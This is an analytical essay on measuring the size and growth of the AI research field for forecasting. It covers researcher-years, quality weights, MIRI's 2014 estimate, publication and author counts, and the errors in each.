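# Estimating the Size of the AI Research Field, Past and Present, with Adjustments for Research Quality

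## What is being counted, and why forecasters want it

The size of the artificial intelligence (AI) research field can mean the number of people doing AI research or the amount of research they do. These can grow at different rates, because people differ in how much of their working time they spend on AI and how much a year of their work contributes. Forecasters of AI progress mostly care about the amount of research. They want to know how much work it took to get from the field's beginnings in the 1950s to its present state, and how fast the yearly amount is growing, because both bear on how soon further progress might come.

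In February 2015, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI development, published *Possible Empirical Investigations*, a list of empirical questions that mattered to its forecasts and looked fairly easy to answer. One proposal was to estimate the past and present size of the AI field, preferably with some plausible correction for quality. AI Impacts suggested studying a few random samples in depth, perhaps with the help of expert opinion, and using the results to adjust the overall count. It did not specify whether the samples should consist of people, papers or research groups. It also proposed comparing AI's spending on hardware with its spending on researchers. Jonah Sinick and a co-author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, had already used "quality-adjusted researcher years" as a unit in a rough count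 in 2014.

### Researcher-years and calendar years

A researcher-year is the work of one full-time equivalent (FTE) over one year. One person working full time counts as one FTE, as do two people working half time.

Forecasters can instead count calendar years. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains a simple forecast that treats every year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 as one failed attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with human-level abilities in all areas. This method counts 65 failures by 2021 and gives 1957, when the field was tiny, the same weight as 2020.

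If progress comes from work, this looks wrong. Suppose the number of researchers has doubled every five years for a long time. Then each five-year stretch contains about as much work as all of the field's earlier history, so failing to reach a goal in the latest stretch is about as informative as all the earlier failures combined.

Tom Davidson built this thought into Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for a philanthropic funder. He borrowed a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

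dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of the technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier progress makes later research more productive, and negative if earlier progress makes it less productive, for instance because the easy ideas have already been found. A does not grow in a year when nobody does research.

However, Davidson points out that if the number of researchers grows at a constant exponential rate, then in the long run the cumulative total of researcher-years also grows by a constant percentage each year. A forecaster who measures progress in percentage increases of that total will then count the same number of increases every year, and might as well have counted years. Counting researcher-years is more useful than counting years when growth speeds up or slows down, or when AI grows faster or slower than the other fields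 from which the forecaster took a base rate.

The growth rate therefore matters a good deal. Davidson wanted the average growth in the number of AI researchers, ideally controlling for their quality, but none of the sources he reviewed reported it directly. They contained researcher numbers at single dates, conference attendance and paper counts, which suggested anything from 3% to 21% growth a year. A field growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while one growing at 21% takes less than four.

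Even a perfect count of researcher-years would leave out other inputs. Sinick and his co-author list funding and computing power alongside researcher-years, and mention ideas that AI borrows from neighbouring fields such as statistics.

### Choosing what to count

Anyone estimating the size of the field has to decide what counts as AI, who counts as a researcher, and whether to measure the people active in a given year, the newcomers, or all the work done so far.

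AI research can be defined very narrowly. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a survey that counted as researchers the people who published at 21 leading AI conferences. Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, used a broader definition, looking for any scholarly engagement with AI in roughly 80 million publications from 20 scientific fields. Publications engaging with AI increased about thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022, or around 7% a year. A chemist who trains a neural network to predict reaction yields could fall under the broader definition but probably not the narrower one.

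The better boundary depends on the forecast. A forecaster predicting advances in AI methods should probably leave the chemist out, unless she also improves the methods, but one interested in the spread of AI through science should keep her in. A boundary that moves over time is a more serious problem, and it will move if authors start using the label "AI" for work that their predecessors called statistics or signal processing.

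The *Frascati Manual 2015*, written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for statisticians who measure research and development (R&D), sets an international standard for who counts as a researcher. It defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". The classification depends on the tasks a person performs, not on job title, degree or seniority. Doctoral students engaged in R&D count as researchers for practical purposes, and so do managers who plan the scientific side of a project.

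This standard is hard to apply to AI companies. The OECD lists preparing computer programs and carrying out experiments among the typical tasks of technicians, who normally work under a researcher's supervision, but it also lists developing software and conducting experiments among researchers' tasks. An engineer who writes and runs the training code for a new model could count as either, depending on how much of the thinking is hers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI systems could speed up their own development, warns that a company's employee count does not necessarily track its researcher count, and asks AI companies for staff figures that separate researchers from engineers and senior people from junior ones.

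Headcount is the number of distinct people who count as AI researchers at a given time. Double counting easily inflates it. Both employers count a professor who also consults for a company, for example, so the OECD notes that the total may be closer to a sum of jobs. Counting in full-time equivalents (FTEs) avoids most of this, because by convention nobody can account for more than one FTE in a year. A person's FTE is the hours they actually spend on R&D divided by the hours people conventionally work. In the manual's examples, a full-time employee who spends 30% of her time on R&D for a year is 0.3 FTE, and someone on a 40% contract who works for half the year and spends 60% of their working time on R&D is 0.12 FTE. The OECD recommends leaving anyone below 0.1 FTE, or about 20 working days a year, out of the headcount.

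The OECD wants both measures because each misleads on its own. Counting only people whose main job is research misses much of the research that university teachers and consultants do, while counting everyone who does any research treats a few weeks' work as a full year's.

The remaining choice is between the stock (everyone active in a given year), the inflow (everyone who joins in that year) and the cumulative total of researcher-years since some starting date. Take a hypothetical field of 10,000 people that grows by 14.9% a year and loses 5% of its members annually. It needs about 1,990 newcomers to reach 11,490 the next year, when they will make up 17% of the field. If new researchers take a few years to become good, rapid growth by itself holds down the average quality of the stock. After many years of growth at 14.9%, the cumulative total is between seven and eight times the latest year's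 figure.

### From headcount to effort

A quality weight is a number for how much a researcher's year of work contributes, relative to a reference researcher whose weight is 1. Multiplying a researcher-year by its quality weight gives a quality-adjusted researcher-year, and the sum of these over everyone in the field in a given year is the field's effective research effort, E. It splits into three factors:

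E = N × f × q

N is the headcount, f is the average share of working time that these people spend on AI research, and q is the average quality weight. N × f is the number of researcher-years.

The average in q must be taken over researcher-years, not people. Suppose a field has two members, one who works full time on AI and has a weight of 2, and another who spends a fifth of her time on it and has a weight of 0.5. Their effective effort is 2 + 0.1 = 2.1. The plain average of their weights is 1.25, and with N = 2 and f = 0.6, the formula would give only 1.5. If each person's weight counts in proportion to her time, the average rises to 1.75 and the formula gives the correct 2.1. The difference matters if the best researchers also tend to work on AI full time.

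The reference researcher must also stay the same from year to year. If judges compare each researcher with the typical researcher of the same year, average quality will be near 1 in every year and the adjustment will not change the trend.

Because E is a product, its growth factor is the product of the growth factors of its parts:

1 + g_E = (1 + g_N) × (1 + g_f) × (1 + g_q)

where each g is a yearly growth rate. For small rates, adding them up is close enough.

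In an invented example, headcount doubles every five years (14.9% a year), people keep giving half their time to AI research, and average quality falls by 5% a year. Quality-adjusted effort then grows by a factor of 1.149 × 0.95, or about 9.1% a year, and doubles in about eight years.

| Year | Headcount (N) | Researcher-years (N × f) | Average quality weight (q) | Effective research effort (E) |
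|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.77 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0.60 | 12,000 |
| 20 | 160,000 | 80,000 | 0.36 | 28,700 |

After twenty years there are sixteen times as many people and less than six times as much effective research.

A 5% yearly fall in average quality is probably on the high side, though there is some evidence of a decline. According to a US National Science Foundation passage cited by Sinick and his co-author, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price concluded in 1961 that the number of scientists had tended to double about every 15 years, while measures of higher-quality science doubled only every 20. If higher-quality work were all that counted, those figures would imply that average quality fell by about 1.1% a year. Price was writing about science as a whole, over centuries, and AI in the 2020s may well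 be different. A field with very high pay could attract stronger people as it grows, in which case g_q would be positive and headcount would understate the growth in effort.

### Level and growth

Every count of AI researchers is wrong by some factor. How much this matters depends on whether the factor changes.

Suppose a database covers half of all AI researchers. If the true headcount grows from 10,000 to 20,000 in five years, the recorded number grows from 5,000 to 10,000. The database misses half the researchers but still gives the correct growth rate, because constant coverage cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's. If coverage instead rises from 50% to 70% over the same five years, the recorded number grows from 5,000 to 14,000, and apparent growth is 22.9% a year rather than 14.9%. It would be impossible to tell from the recorded counts alone that about 7% a year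 of this growth came from better coverage.

The cancellation works only if the error is a constant proportion. A source that always misses the same 2,000 people, say the staff of a few secretive laboratories, would show 8,000 growing to 18,000, which is more than a doubling.

The same goes for quality weights. The growth rate of E doesn't change if expert judges are twice as generous as they should be towards everyone, or if choosing a stronger reference researcher shrinks all the weights by the same factor. But if the judges are generous only towards older work, because they have had decades to see which of it mattered, the estimated growth rate will be too low.

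For several purposes, forecasters need only the growth rate of the number of researchers. Davidson's forecast uses steps of a 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years, and that percentage stays the same if every year's count is wrong by the same proportion. Economists also need only growth rates to study returns to research, which they calculate by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Cunningham and colleagues apply this ratio to AI, including both computing power and people in their measure of effort. If people were the only input, a forecaster who used headcount growth instead of effort growth for the invented field above would get a return nearly two-fifths too low. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also compares growth rates, starting from the point when AI systems together do about as much research as humans do.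 In its conservative scenario, the number of human researchers then grows 4% a year while AI research effort grows fivefold each year. Because the starting point fixes the ratio of AI to human research, the comparison doesn't require knowing how many researchers there are.

Forecasters need the level when they compare AI with something outside the series. Davidson considered comparing AI's total researcher-years with the number that ambitious technological goals have typically taken, but he chose another method. AI Impacts was interested in the ratio of hardware spending to researcher spending, which also requires the level because researcher spending is the number of researchers times their pay.

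The more recent *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) converts computing capacity into researchers. It starts from an estimate that OpenAI could generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and divides this by about 500,000 tokens for a human researcher's day of work, a figure from a benchmark of AI research tasks. The result is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of ten either way. This assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as present ones. Twenty million would add 400 times as many researchers as a human field of 50,000 full-time researchers, or 40 times as many as a field of 500,000. Both comparisons also assume that a year of work by an automated researcher deserves the same quality weight as a year of work by a human.

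## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's count of 2014

Luke Muehlhauser and Sinick seem to have been the first to try to measure the size of the AI field for forecasting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their post on its blog on 28 January 2014. They also had a more practical reason. If a few funders or research groups accounted for most of the work, anyone who wanted the field to take its long-term social consequences more seriously would know whom to approach.

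The post estimates what share of computer science is AI, but gives no figure for the number of AI researchers. It suggests that readers combine this share with their general sense of how big computer science is.

### The case for a ratio

Suppose some source gives an estimate E1 of a true quantity Q1 for AI, such as the number of papers, and an estimate E2 of the corresponding quantity Q2 for computer science. Call the factors by which the estimates are off F1 and F2. Then:

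E1/E2 = (Q1/Q2) × (F1/F2)

Muehlhauser and Sinick argue that F1/F2 will be closer to 1 than F1 is, because some errors distort the AI and computer science figures in the same way. For example, their main source, the scholarly search engine Microsoft Academic Search, created author profiles automatically from the names on papers and often made several for the same person. In *The silent fading of an academic search engine*, Orduña-Malea, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2014) found 14 entries for the historian Derek de Solla Price. If duplicates inflate both author counts by 30%, the ratio is still correct.

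However, the method helps only if the errors the two figures share outweigh their separate ones. Suppose F1 and F2 are equally uncertain in percentage terms, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical percentage error in the ratio is then √(2(1 − ρ)) times that in either count alone. With no correlation, the ratio's error is about 40% larger than a single count's. At ρ = 0.5 the two errors are equal, and at ρ = 0.9 the ratio's error is less than half as large.

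Duplicate profiles probably meet this condition, but the definition of AI doesn't, because counting computer vision as AI changes the AI figure a lot without changing the computer science figure.

Uneven coverage can also distort the ratio. Microsoft Academic Search held about 2.3 million records for 2010 but only 8,147 for 2013, because Microsoft had largely stopped updating it. Orduña-Malea and colleagues found that 685 of the 2013 records were in computer science, and 162 of those came from a single journal, the *International Journal of Advanced Research in Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone calculating AI's share of computer science from that year's records would have got about 24% from this journal alone. Muehlhauser and Sinick's publication figures aren't affected because they stop at 2010.

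### What the measures gave

Microsoft Academic Search had a heading for artificial intelligence and separate headings for three related subjects: natural language and speech, machine learning and pattern recognition, and computer vision. The post gives most of its figures both with and without these three subjects.

| Measure | Computer science | AI | AI share | Share with related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
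| Authors | 1.6 million | 0.26 million | 16% | 39% |
| Journals | 1,360 | 106 | 8% | 13% |
| Publications, 2005–2010 | n/a | n/a | about 10% | about 20% |
| Conferences | 3,519 | 361 | 10% | 16% |
| Members of professional societies | 85,000 | 7,000 | 8% | n/a |
| US National Science Foundation funding, 2011 | $636 million | $56 million | 9% | n/a |
| Organisations | 11,338 | 7,125 | 63% | 192% |

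The 8% in the society figures is the size of the Computational Intelligence Society relative to the Computer Society. Both are part of the engineering association IEEE, but they are separate societies, so the 8% is not strictly a share.

The funding figure depends on a guess. In 2011, $169 million of the foundation's computer science money went to its Information and Intelligent Systems division, which had three programmes. Muehlhauser and Sinick counted one of these, Robust Intelligence, as AI and assumed that it received a third of the division's money. AI's share of the computer science money would be 13% if the programme received half, and 4% if it received a sixth.

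They also searched Google Scholar for "artificial intelligence" and "computer science", and report that the first phrase got about 30% as many hits as the second. That roughly matches the figures in their footnote for recent years, 27% for 2011 and 32% for 2012, but the footnote gives 65% for all years together. Hits for "computer science" also fell by a third between 2011 and 2012, which surely reflects the search engine and not the research. As the post points out, a paper can contain the phrase "artificial intelligence" without being AI research, and many computer science papers never use the words "computer science".

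### Is 10% right?

Muehlhauser and Sinick conclude that there was about a tenth as much AI research as computer science research. Under the narrow definition, the AI figures for journals, publications, conferences, society members and funding are all between 8% and 10% of the computer science figures. Muehlhauser and Sinick give less weight to the number of authors, which they think is a worse measure of the amount of research than the number of publications, and less still to the number of organisations.

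They call the organisation figures a puzzle and suggest that the two communities may have different norms, or that the database may count organisations inconsistently. A simpler explanation is that an organisation needs only one AI paper to get onto the AI list. If each computer science paper has a 10% chance of being about AI, an organisation with ten papers has a 1 − 0.9^10 = 65% chance of having at least one AI paper. Real organisations vary greatly in size and specialisation, but 63% is about what one would expect if AI made up a tenth of the papers.

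The 192% presumably results from double counting. A university that works on AI, language, learning and vision appears on four lists, so adding up the lists counts it four times. Such overlap was common in the database. When Orduña-Malea and colleagues collected the ten highest-ranked organisations in each of its subfields, they got 2,053 entries but only 346 different institutions.

The same thing happens to authors on a smaller scale. Someone who has written one paper on AI and nine on databases counts as one AI author and one computer science author, so 16% of authors could easily be doing 10% of the work. The 39%, like the 192%, includes some people more than once.

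So the outliers aren't a strong reason to doubt the 10%. I worry more about the figures that agree, because the author, journal, publication, conference and organisation counts all come from Microsoft Academic Search and use its classification. If the database put too few papers under "artificial intelligence", these counts would all be too low and still agree.

The estimate depends even more on which subfields count as AI. Most people would now include machine learning, language processing and computer vision, which raises AI's share of computer science publications to about 20%. That is an upper limit, since a paper can appear under several headings. By the database's classification, the broader field therefore made up between 10% and 20% of computer science publications, and the post leaves open which end is more representative.

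Turning the share into a number of people adds far more uncertainty. A tenth of the database's 1.6 million computer science authors is 160,000, but this includes duplicates and people who stopped publishing long ago. *Empirical Evidences in Citation-Based Search Engines* (Orduña-Malea, Ayllón and colleagues, 2014) reports that 22% of Stanford University's profiles had been inactive since 2000. The post also cites a US Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 26,700 computer and information science researchers in the United States, a tenth of which is about 2,700. The rest of the world can't plausibly account for the whole sixtyfold gap, so most of it must come from different definitions of a researcher.

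### Growth

According to Microsoft Academic Search, the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, and then grew by about 50% every five years until 2010. The first rate is at least 14.9% a year, or at least a 64-fold increase over the thirty years. The second is about 8.4% a year, or about a 3.4-fold increase over the fifteen years. Publications in machine learning and pattern recognition grew in a similar way.

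Some of the early growth may only reflect the database's more complete coverage of later papers. If, hypothetically, it held 30% of the AI papers from 1965 and 80% of those from 1995, a recorded 64-fold increase would correspond to a true increase of 24-fold, or 11% a year.

Orduña-Malea and colleagues collected yearly totals for the whole database, across all sciences, which rose from 1.27 million records for 2000 to 2.35 million for 2010, or 6.4% a year. The number of AI papers grew only about two percentage points a year faster. It didn't grow noticeably faster than computer science as a whole, since AI's share is roughly the same in every five-year period from 1990 to 2010 in the post's figures. Much of the growth in AI papers over those years was growth in recorded papers generally, whether because scientists wrote more or because the database covered more of their work.

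Muehlhauser and Sinick say they did not study the growth in the number of AI researchers closely enough to make a meaningful estimate. As a "very weak proxy" they offer the number of all researchers in OECD countries, which grew by about 3.3% a year from 1995 to 2005. They also report that the budget of the National Science Foundation's Information and Intelligent Systems division rose by 530% between 1996 and 2011, or 13% a year. Over fifteen years, the field would grow by a factor of 1.6 at the first rate and 6.3 at the second. Growth in publications falls between the two, but the number of papers per person can change too, and the post cites work showing that the number of co-authors per paper has risen.

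### The Turing Award as a check on quality

Nearly all of these measures concern quantity. The only attempt to measure quality uses prizes. If AI makes up a tenth of computer science and wins about a tenth of its prizes, AI research may be similar in quality to computer science research as a whole.

The main prize is the Turing Award, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives each year for lasting contributions to computing. The post's text attributes six of 46 awards to AI, or 13%, but its footnote lists seven award years and nine people: Marvin Minsky (1969), John McCarthy (1971), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1975), Robin Milner (1991), Edward Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy (1994), Leslie Valiant (2010) and Judea Pearl (2011). *A. M. Turing Award*, a page by ACM's AI group, SIGAI, lists the same nine people. There were also 47 awards from 1966 to 2012, not 46, so the corrected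 share is seven of 47, or 15%.

There is a case for excluding Milner, which would bring the count back to six. He won partly for mechanising a system of logic, but also for a programming language and a theory of communicating processes. Valiant is debatable too. His citation, which the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Leslie G. Valiant* reproduces, is for the theory of computation, with a mathematical theory of learning from examples as one of several contributions. Excluding both men leaves AI with five of 47 awards, or 11%.

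These corrections are small compared with the effect of chance. If each award has the same probability of going to AI, seven out of 47 is compatible with a probability of about 7% to 28% (95% Wilson interval). That probability would be 0.7 to 2.8 times AI's share of computer science research if the share was 10%, and 0.4 to 1.4 times if it was 20%. So this check doesn't show whether AI research was better or worse than the average for computer science.

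The assumption of a constant probability is also doubtful. AI won three of the first ten awards, two of the next 34, and two of the three after that. Later awards haven't settled whether the probability is constant. AI researchers won in 2018 and 2024, while the 2025 award went to quantum information science (ACM, 2026). AI has now won nine of 60 awards, still 15%, with an interval from 8% to 26%.

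The post's other prize, the Nevanlinna Prize, adds almost no evidence. MacTutor's *IMU Rolf Nevanlinna Prize* lists eight winners up to 2010, all honoured for mathematical work on information science. Muehlhauser and Sinick count one of them as AI, the 1986 winner, again Valiant. The tribute on the International Mathematical Union's *Nevanlinna Prize 1986* page praises his theoretical computer science, above all his theory of counting problems, and doesn't mention learning or AI. Even if he counts, one winner in eight is compatible with an AI share anywhere from 2% to 47%.

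More prizes would narrow these ranges, but prizes reflect only the best work. Two fields of 1,000 people could each have ten outstanding researchers with a quality weight of 20, while everyone else has a weight of 1 in the first field and 0.5 in the second. Both fields might win the same number of prizes, although average quality would be 1.19 in the first and about 0.70 in the second. Prizes also cannot show whether average quality is changing, because there is one Turing Award a year however large the field becomes.

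### What the post left undone

Muehlhauser and Sinick describe their findings as "quick and dirty" and say that the data can't support a robust conclusion. They had not looked at funding from the US military's research agencies, from companies such as Microsoft, Google and IBM, or from anywhere outside the United States, so the $56 million is one programme's estimated budget and a poor guide to what the world spent on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Presentation on AI Risk Status* repeats this figure and the 7,125 organisations on a slide, but warns that most funding came from private companies and was hard to tally.

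They had not estimated quality-adjusted researcher-years either. They thought that studying the research itself might be considerably more informative than any of their figures.

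## Counting authors in publication databases

Muehlhauser and Sinick could estimate AI's share of computer science from Microsoft's database, but not the number of people working on AI. Several organisations have since published headcounts of AI researchers. Counting authors at a few leading venues gives about 20,000 people, while a broad count that excludes China gives more than 500,000.

Anyone who counts researchers from publications has to select the AI papers, work out which names belong to the same person, decide how recently someone must have published to count as active, and convert the headcount into full-time equivalents. Some of these steps tend to make the count too high and others too low, so a total can look plausible even when it contains large errors that cancel out.

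### Selecting the papers

The simplest method is a keyword search. Searching for "neural network" finds many AI papers, but it also finds biology papers about actual neurons and misses AI papers that use other words. Because vocabulary changes, a list of today's terms will probably miss many papers from the 1980s, when researchers wrote about expert systems, so the early field will look too small and its growth too fast. A list from the 1980s would miss recent papers and make growth look too slow.

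Another method is to count everyone who publishes at AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) collected the names of researchers who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, in order to find people to survey. Nearly everything at these venues is AI research, but the count is too low for the field as a whole because most AI research appears elsewhere, including at the main conferences on computer vision and language processing.

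The third method is an automatic classifier, which usually works from a paper's title and abstract. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, uses one to classify English-language computer science publications in OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work. The classifier searches for 15,000 computer science topics, first by exact match and then by similarity of meaning, and removes topics that don't fit with the rest. The report counts about 102,000 AI publications for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024, when AI made up 41% of computer science. Muehlhauser and Sinick estimated a share between 10% and 20% for 2005 to 2010. AI's share has surely grown, but it's unclear by how much because the two classifications differ.

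These choices have a huge effect on the number of papers counted. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) describes a report by the company Dongbi Technology Data and an office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, which used "high-quality publication data" and found only 14,786 AI papers for 2024. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) gives 60,000 for the same year, using the Dimensions database of the research technology company Digital Science. *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (Yicai, 2025) cites a white paper that counted 273,900 AI publications from China alone, which it put at 29% of the world's total. That implies about 940,000 worldwide, or 64 times Dongbi's figure.

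Broad definitions usually include papers that apply AI as well as those that develop it. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) uses such a definition, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers publications in English and Chinese, including books, theses and papers in online repositories. The center's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) attributes 459,932 English-language AI articles from 2019 to 2024 to China, a quarter of the total, so worldwide output in English must have been roughly 300,000 articles a year.

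Growth rates differ much less between the sources. Dongbi's paper count grew by 14.4% a year from 2015 to 2024, Stanford HAI's by 8.8% a year from 2013 to 2024, and Digital Science's by about 8% a year from 2000 to 2024. At these rates, the number of papers doubles every five to nine years. The rates differ partly because they cover different periods.

### Checking a classifier against experts

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a classifier to find papers that apply AI in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and tested it against expert labels. They left out computer science and mathematics, where most work on AI methods appears, because they were studying AI's users rather than its developers.

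Their classifier was a version of BERT, a language model. They first trained it to distinguish papers in eight AI journals and conferences from a random sample of other papers. They then used it to find more venues that published mainly AI, and trained it again on the larger set. It classified 310,957 of 41.3 million papers (0.75%) as using AI.

To test it, they gave 1,320 papers to 12 people with experience in AI research. Three of them labelled each paper without seeing the classifier's answer, and the majority decided. The experts agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.964, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Measured against their labels, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.875. This score combines precision P, the share of flagged papers that really use AI, with recall R, the share of papers using AI that the classifier flags:

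F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score alone doesn't show whether a count of flagged papers is too high or too low. The number of flagged papers divided by the true number equals recall divided by precision. If both are 0.875, the false alarms and the misses cancel and the count is right. If recall is 1 and precision is 0.78, the F1 score is still 0.875, but the count is 29% too high. If recall is 0.78 and precision is 1, the F1 score is the same and the count is 22% too low.

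The error could also be larger in the full database than in the test. Hao and colleagues describe the test papers as randomly sampled, but if AI papers make up 0.75% of the database, a simple random sample of 1,320 would contain only about ten, too few to measure accuracy well. The sample therefore presumably contained extra AI papers. Suppose half the sampled papers did not use AI, and the classifier wrongly flags one in 400 such papers. It would then make one or two such errors in the test but about 100,000 in the full database, a third of all the papers it flagged. In the other direction, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they miss AI use that authors don't mention.

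One of the mistakes they found was a geoscience paper containing the words "representing" and "deep". "Representing" had nothing to do with representation learning, a branch of AI, and "deep" described a degree of uncertainty.

Agreement among experts doesn't settle what should count as AI, either. Hao and colleagues list principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901, among the most common AI methods in the papers they studied. Many forecasters would not call someone an AI researcher for using it.

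### From names to active researchers

A database overcounts authors when it splits one person into several profiles, as Microsoft's often did, and undercounts them when it merges several people into one. OpenAlex uses a model to estimate how likely two author records are to belong to the same person, based on their institutions, co-authors and citations. It then groups the papers with the help of ORCID identifiers, the personal ID numbers many researchers now have.

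A plain list of names has no such safeguard and merges everyone who shares a name, which causes larger errors as the field grows. If researchers drew their names at random from 200,000 equally common ones, a field of 20,000 people would have about 19,000 distinct names, so a count of names would be 5% too low. A field of 100,000 would have about 79,000, which is 21% too low. The count would therefore grow only about fourfold while the field grew fivefold. Real names are far from equally common, so errors of this size would appear in smaller fields.

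The next choice is how long to keep counting people after they publish. Counting only those who published in a single year leaves out everyone who is between papers. Among researchers who stopped publishing and later started again, Hao and colleagues found that 45% of the gaps lasted one year and 77% lasted no more than three. They therefore treated someone as having left research after three years without a paper. The 77% is probably a little high, because the figures leave out long gaps that haven't ended yet, which look like departures.

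Counting everyone who published over a long window includes people who have since left the field. The earlier hypothetical field grows by 14.9% a year and loses 5% of its members annually. If every member publishes every year, a five-year count taken when the field has 10,000 members also includes about 1,400 people who have left. A shorter window misses members who didn't publish during it. If only 60% publish in a given year, a one-year count includes only 6,000 of the 10,000 members. A window of about three years seems a reasonable compromise.

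Some analysts also require authors to have published in consecutive years, which greatly reduces the count. Hao and colleagues found about 1.5 million natural scientists who had published in at least five consecutive years, but only about 526,000 who had done so in at least ten.

The last step is to convert people into FTEs, which is difficult because databases don't record working hours. Counting each author as one FTE clearly overestimates the total. One alternative is to multiply the share of a person's papers that are about AI by the share of her working time spent on research. A professor who spends half her time on research and has written eight papers, two of them about AI, would count as 0.125 FTE. This method misses work on AI projects that never led to a paper, and overcounts co-authors who contributed only an hour of advice.

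The correction can be large for the whole field. According to Stanford HAI, academics produced 68% of the AI publications from 2024 whose authors had a known affiliation. Suppose academics also make up 68% of authors and spend half their time on research, while everyone else spends 90%. Then 100,000 authors amount to about 63,000 researcher-years per year. If the average author spends only half of that research time on AI, the figure falls to about 31,000. These time shares are guesses, and a survey of a few hundred authors would improve them a lot.

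### Narrow and broad counts

| Source | Who is counted | Year | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | People who published at six leading AI venues | 2022 | about 21,800 |
| Ellis, on Digital Science's count | "Active" AI researchers in China | 2024 | 30,000 |
| zhangxinyue, on Dongbi's count | AI researchers in China | 2015–2024 | 52,000 |
| zhangxinyue, on Dongbi's count | AI researchers in the United States | 2015–2024 | over 63,000 |
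| Stanford HAI, with data from Zeki | AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, without China | 2025 | about 523,000 |
| Hao and colleagues | Authors of natural science papers that use AI | 1980–2025 | at most about 1.7 million |

The last two numbers need some arithmetic. Stanford HAI lists authors and inventors by country, and 523,000 is the sum. Hao and colleagues' full sample is 5,377,346 researchers, including those who never used AI. The classifier found 310,957 AI papers with an average of 5.6 authors, so there are about 1.7 million places on the author lists. This is a rough ceiling on the number of scientists who used AI. The actual number is lower, since many must have written more than one of these papers over 45 years.

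Another survey suggests a size between the narrow and broad counts. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 53% more respondents than the one by Grace and colleagues, which had 2,778, but its response rate was only 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues must therefore have invited roughly 100,000 people.

The count depends heavily on definitions, even within one country. Zeki, a company that tracks AI talent, finds 220,520 authors and inventors in the United States, three and a half times Dongbi's number. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports, citing Digital Science, that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. If China has 30,000, Digital Science's figure for the United States must be lower than that, and the highest American figure would be more than seven times the lowest. The sources also differ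 on whether China or the United States is ahead.

Part of the explanation is that Zeki covers data repositories and new models as well as papers. Stanford HAI sometimes calls the people it finds "researchers and developers". About 42% of those in the United States, or some 93,000 people, have a PhD. Many of the others may well do research, but Zeki's total probably includes many engineers who would not count as researchers under the OECD's manual.

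Dongbi counts about 115,000 Chinese and American researchers in total, but it found only 14,786 papers worldwide for 2024. For all of these people to have published that year, each paper would need nearly eight authors from the two countries, with nobody appearing on two papers. The headcounts therefore probably include people who published at any time in the decade. If so, the reported growth of China's AI research workforce from under 10,000 to 52,000 partly reflects names accumulating over the years, and the count would have grown substantially even if the number of active researchers had stayed the same.

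Digital Science's 30,000 could be closer to a count of people active in one year, but the press release doesn't define "active". Digital Science found fewer people in China than Dongbi did, even though its database contains four times as many AI papers for 2024. The most likely reason is that it counted people over a shorter period or required a minimum number of papers.

Missing affiliations also complicate national counts. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39% of the AI publications from 2024. A headcount for one country based on the same records would miss many of its researchers, although a worldwide headcount would not.

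Adding China gives a guess at the world total on Zeki's broad definition. If China has 52 researchers for every 63 in the United States, as Dongbi reports, the total is about 700,000. If China has as many as the United States, Britain and the European Union together, as Digital Science's comparison suggests, the total is about 900,000. Both figures assume that a ratio from a narrow count also holds for a broad one.

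The narrow counts seem a better starting point for forecasting progress in AI methods. But all publication counts leave out company staff who don't publish, and companies produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

### Estimating how many people are missing

When two lists cover the same field, analysts can use their overlap to estimate how many people are on neither. Ecologists call this capture-recapture. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

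Suppose one list of AI researchers has 20,000 people, another has 15,000, and 6,000 are on both. The first list therefore contains 40% of the people on the second. If it also contains 40% of the whole field, the field has 20,000 / 0.4 = 50,000 members. In general,

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared names. The two lists together contain 29,000 different people, so about 21,000 are on neither.

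Estimating the field's size from the overlap between two lists of authors assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. For publications, that is almost certainly false. Someone who writes ten papers a year is likely to be on both lists, and someone who writes one every three years may be on neither. The overlap then consists largely of prolific people, so the first list seems to cover more of the field than it does, and the estimate is too low.

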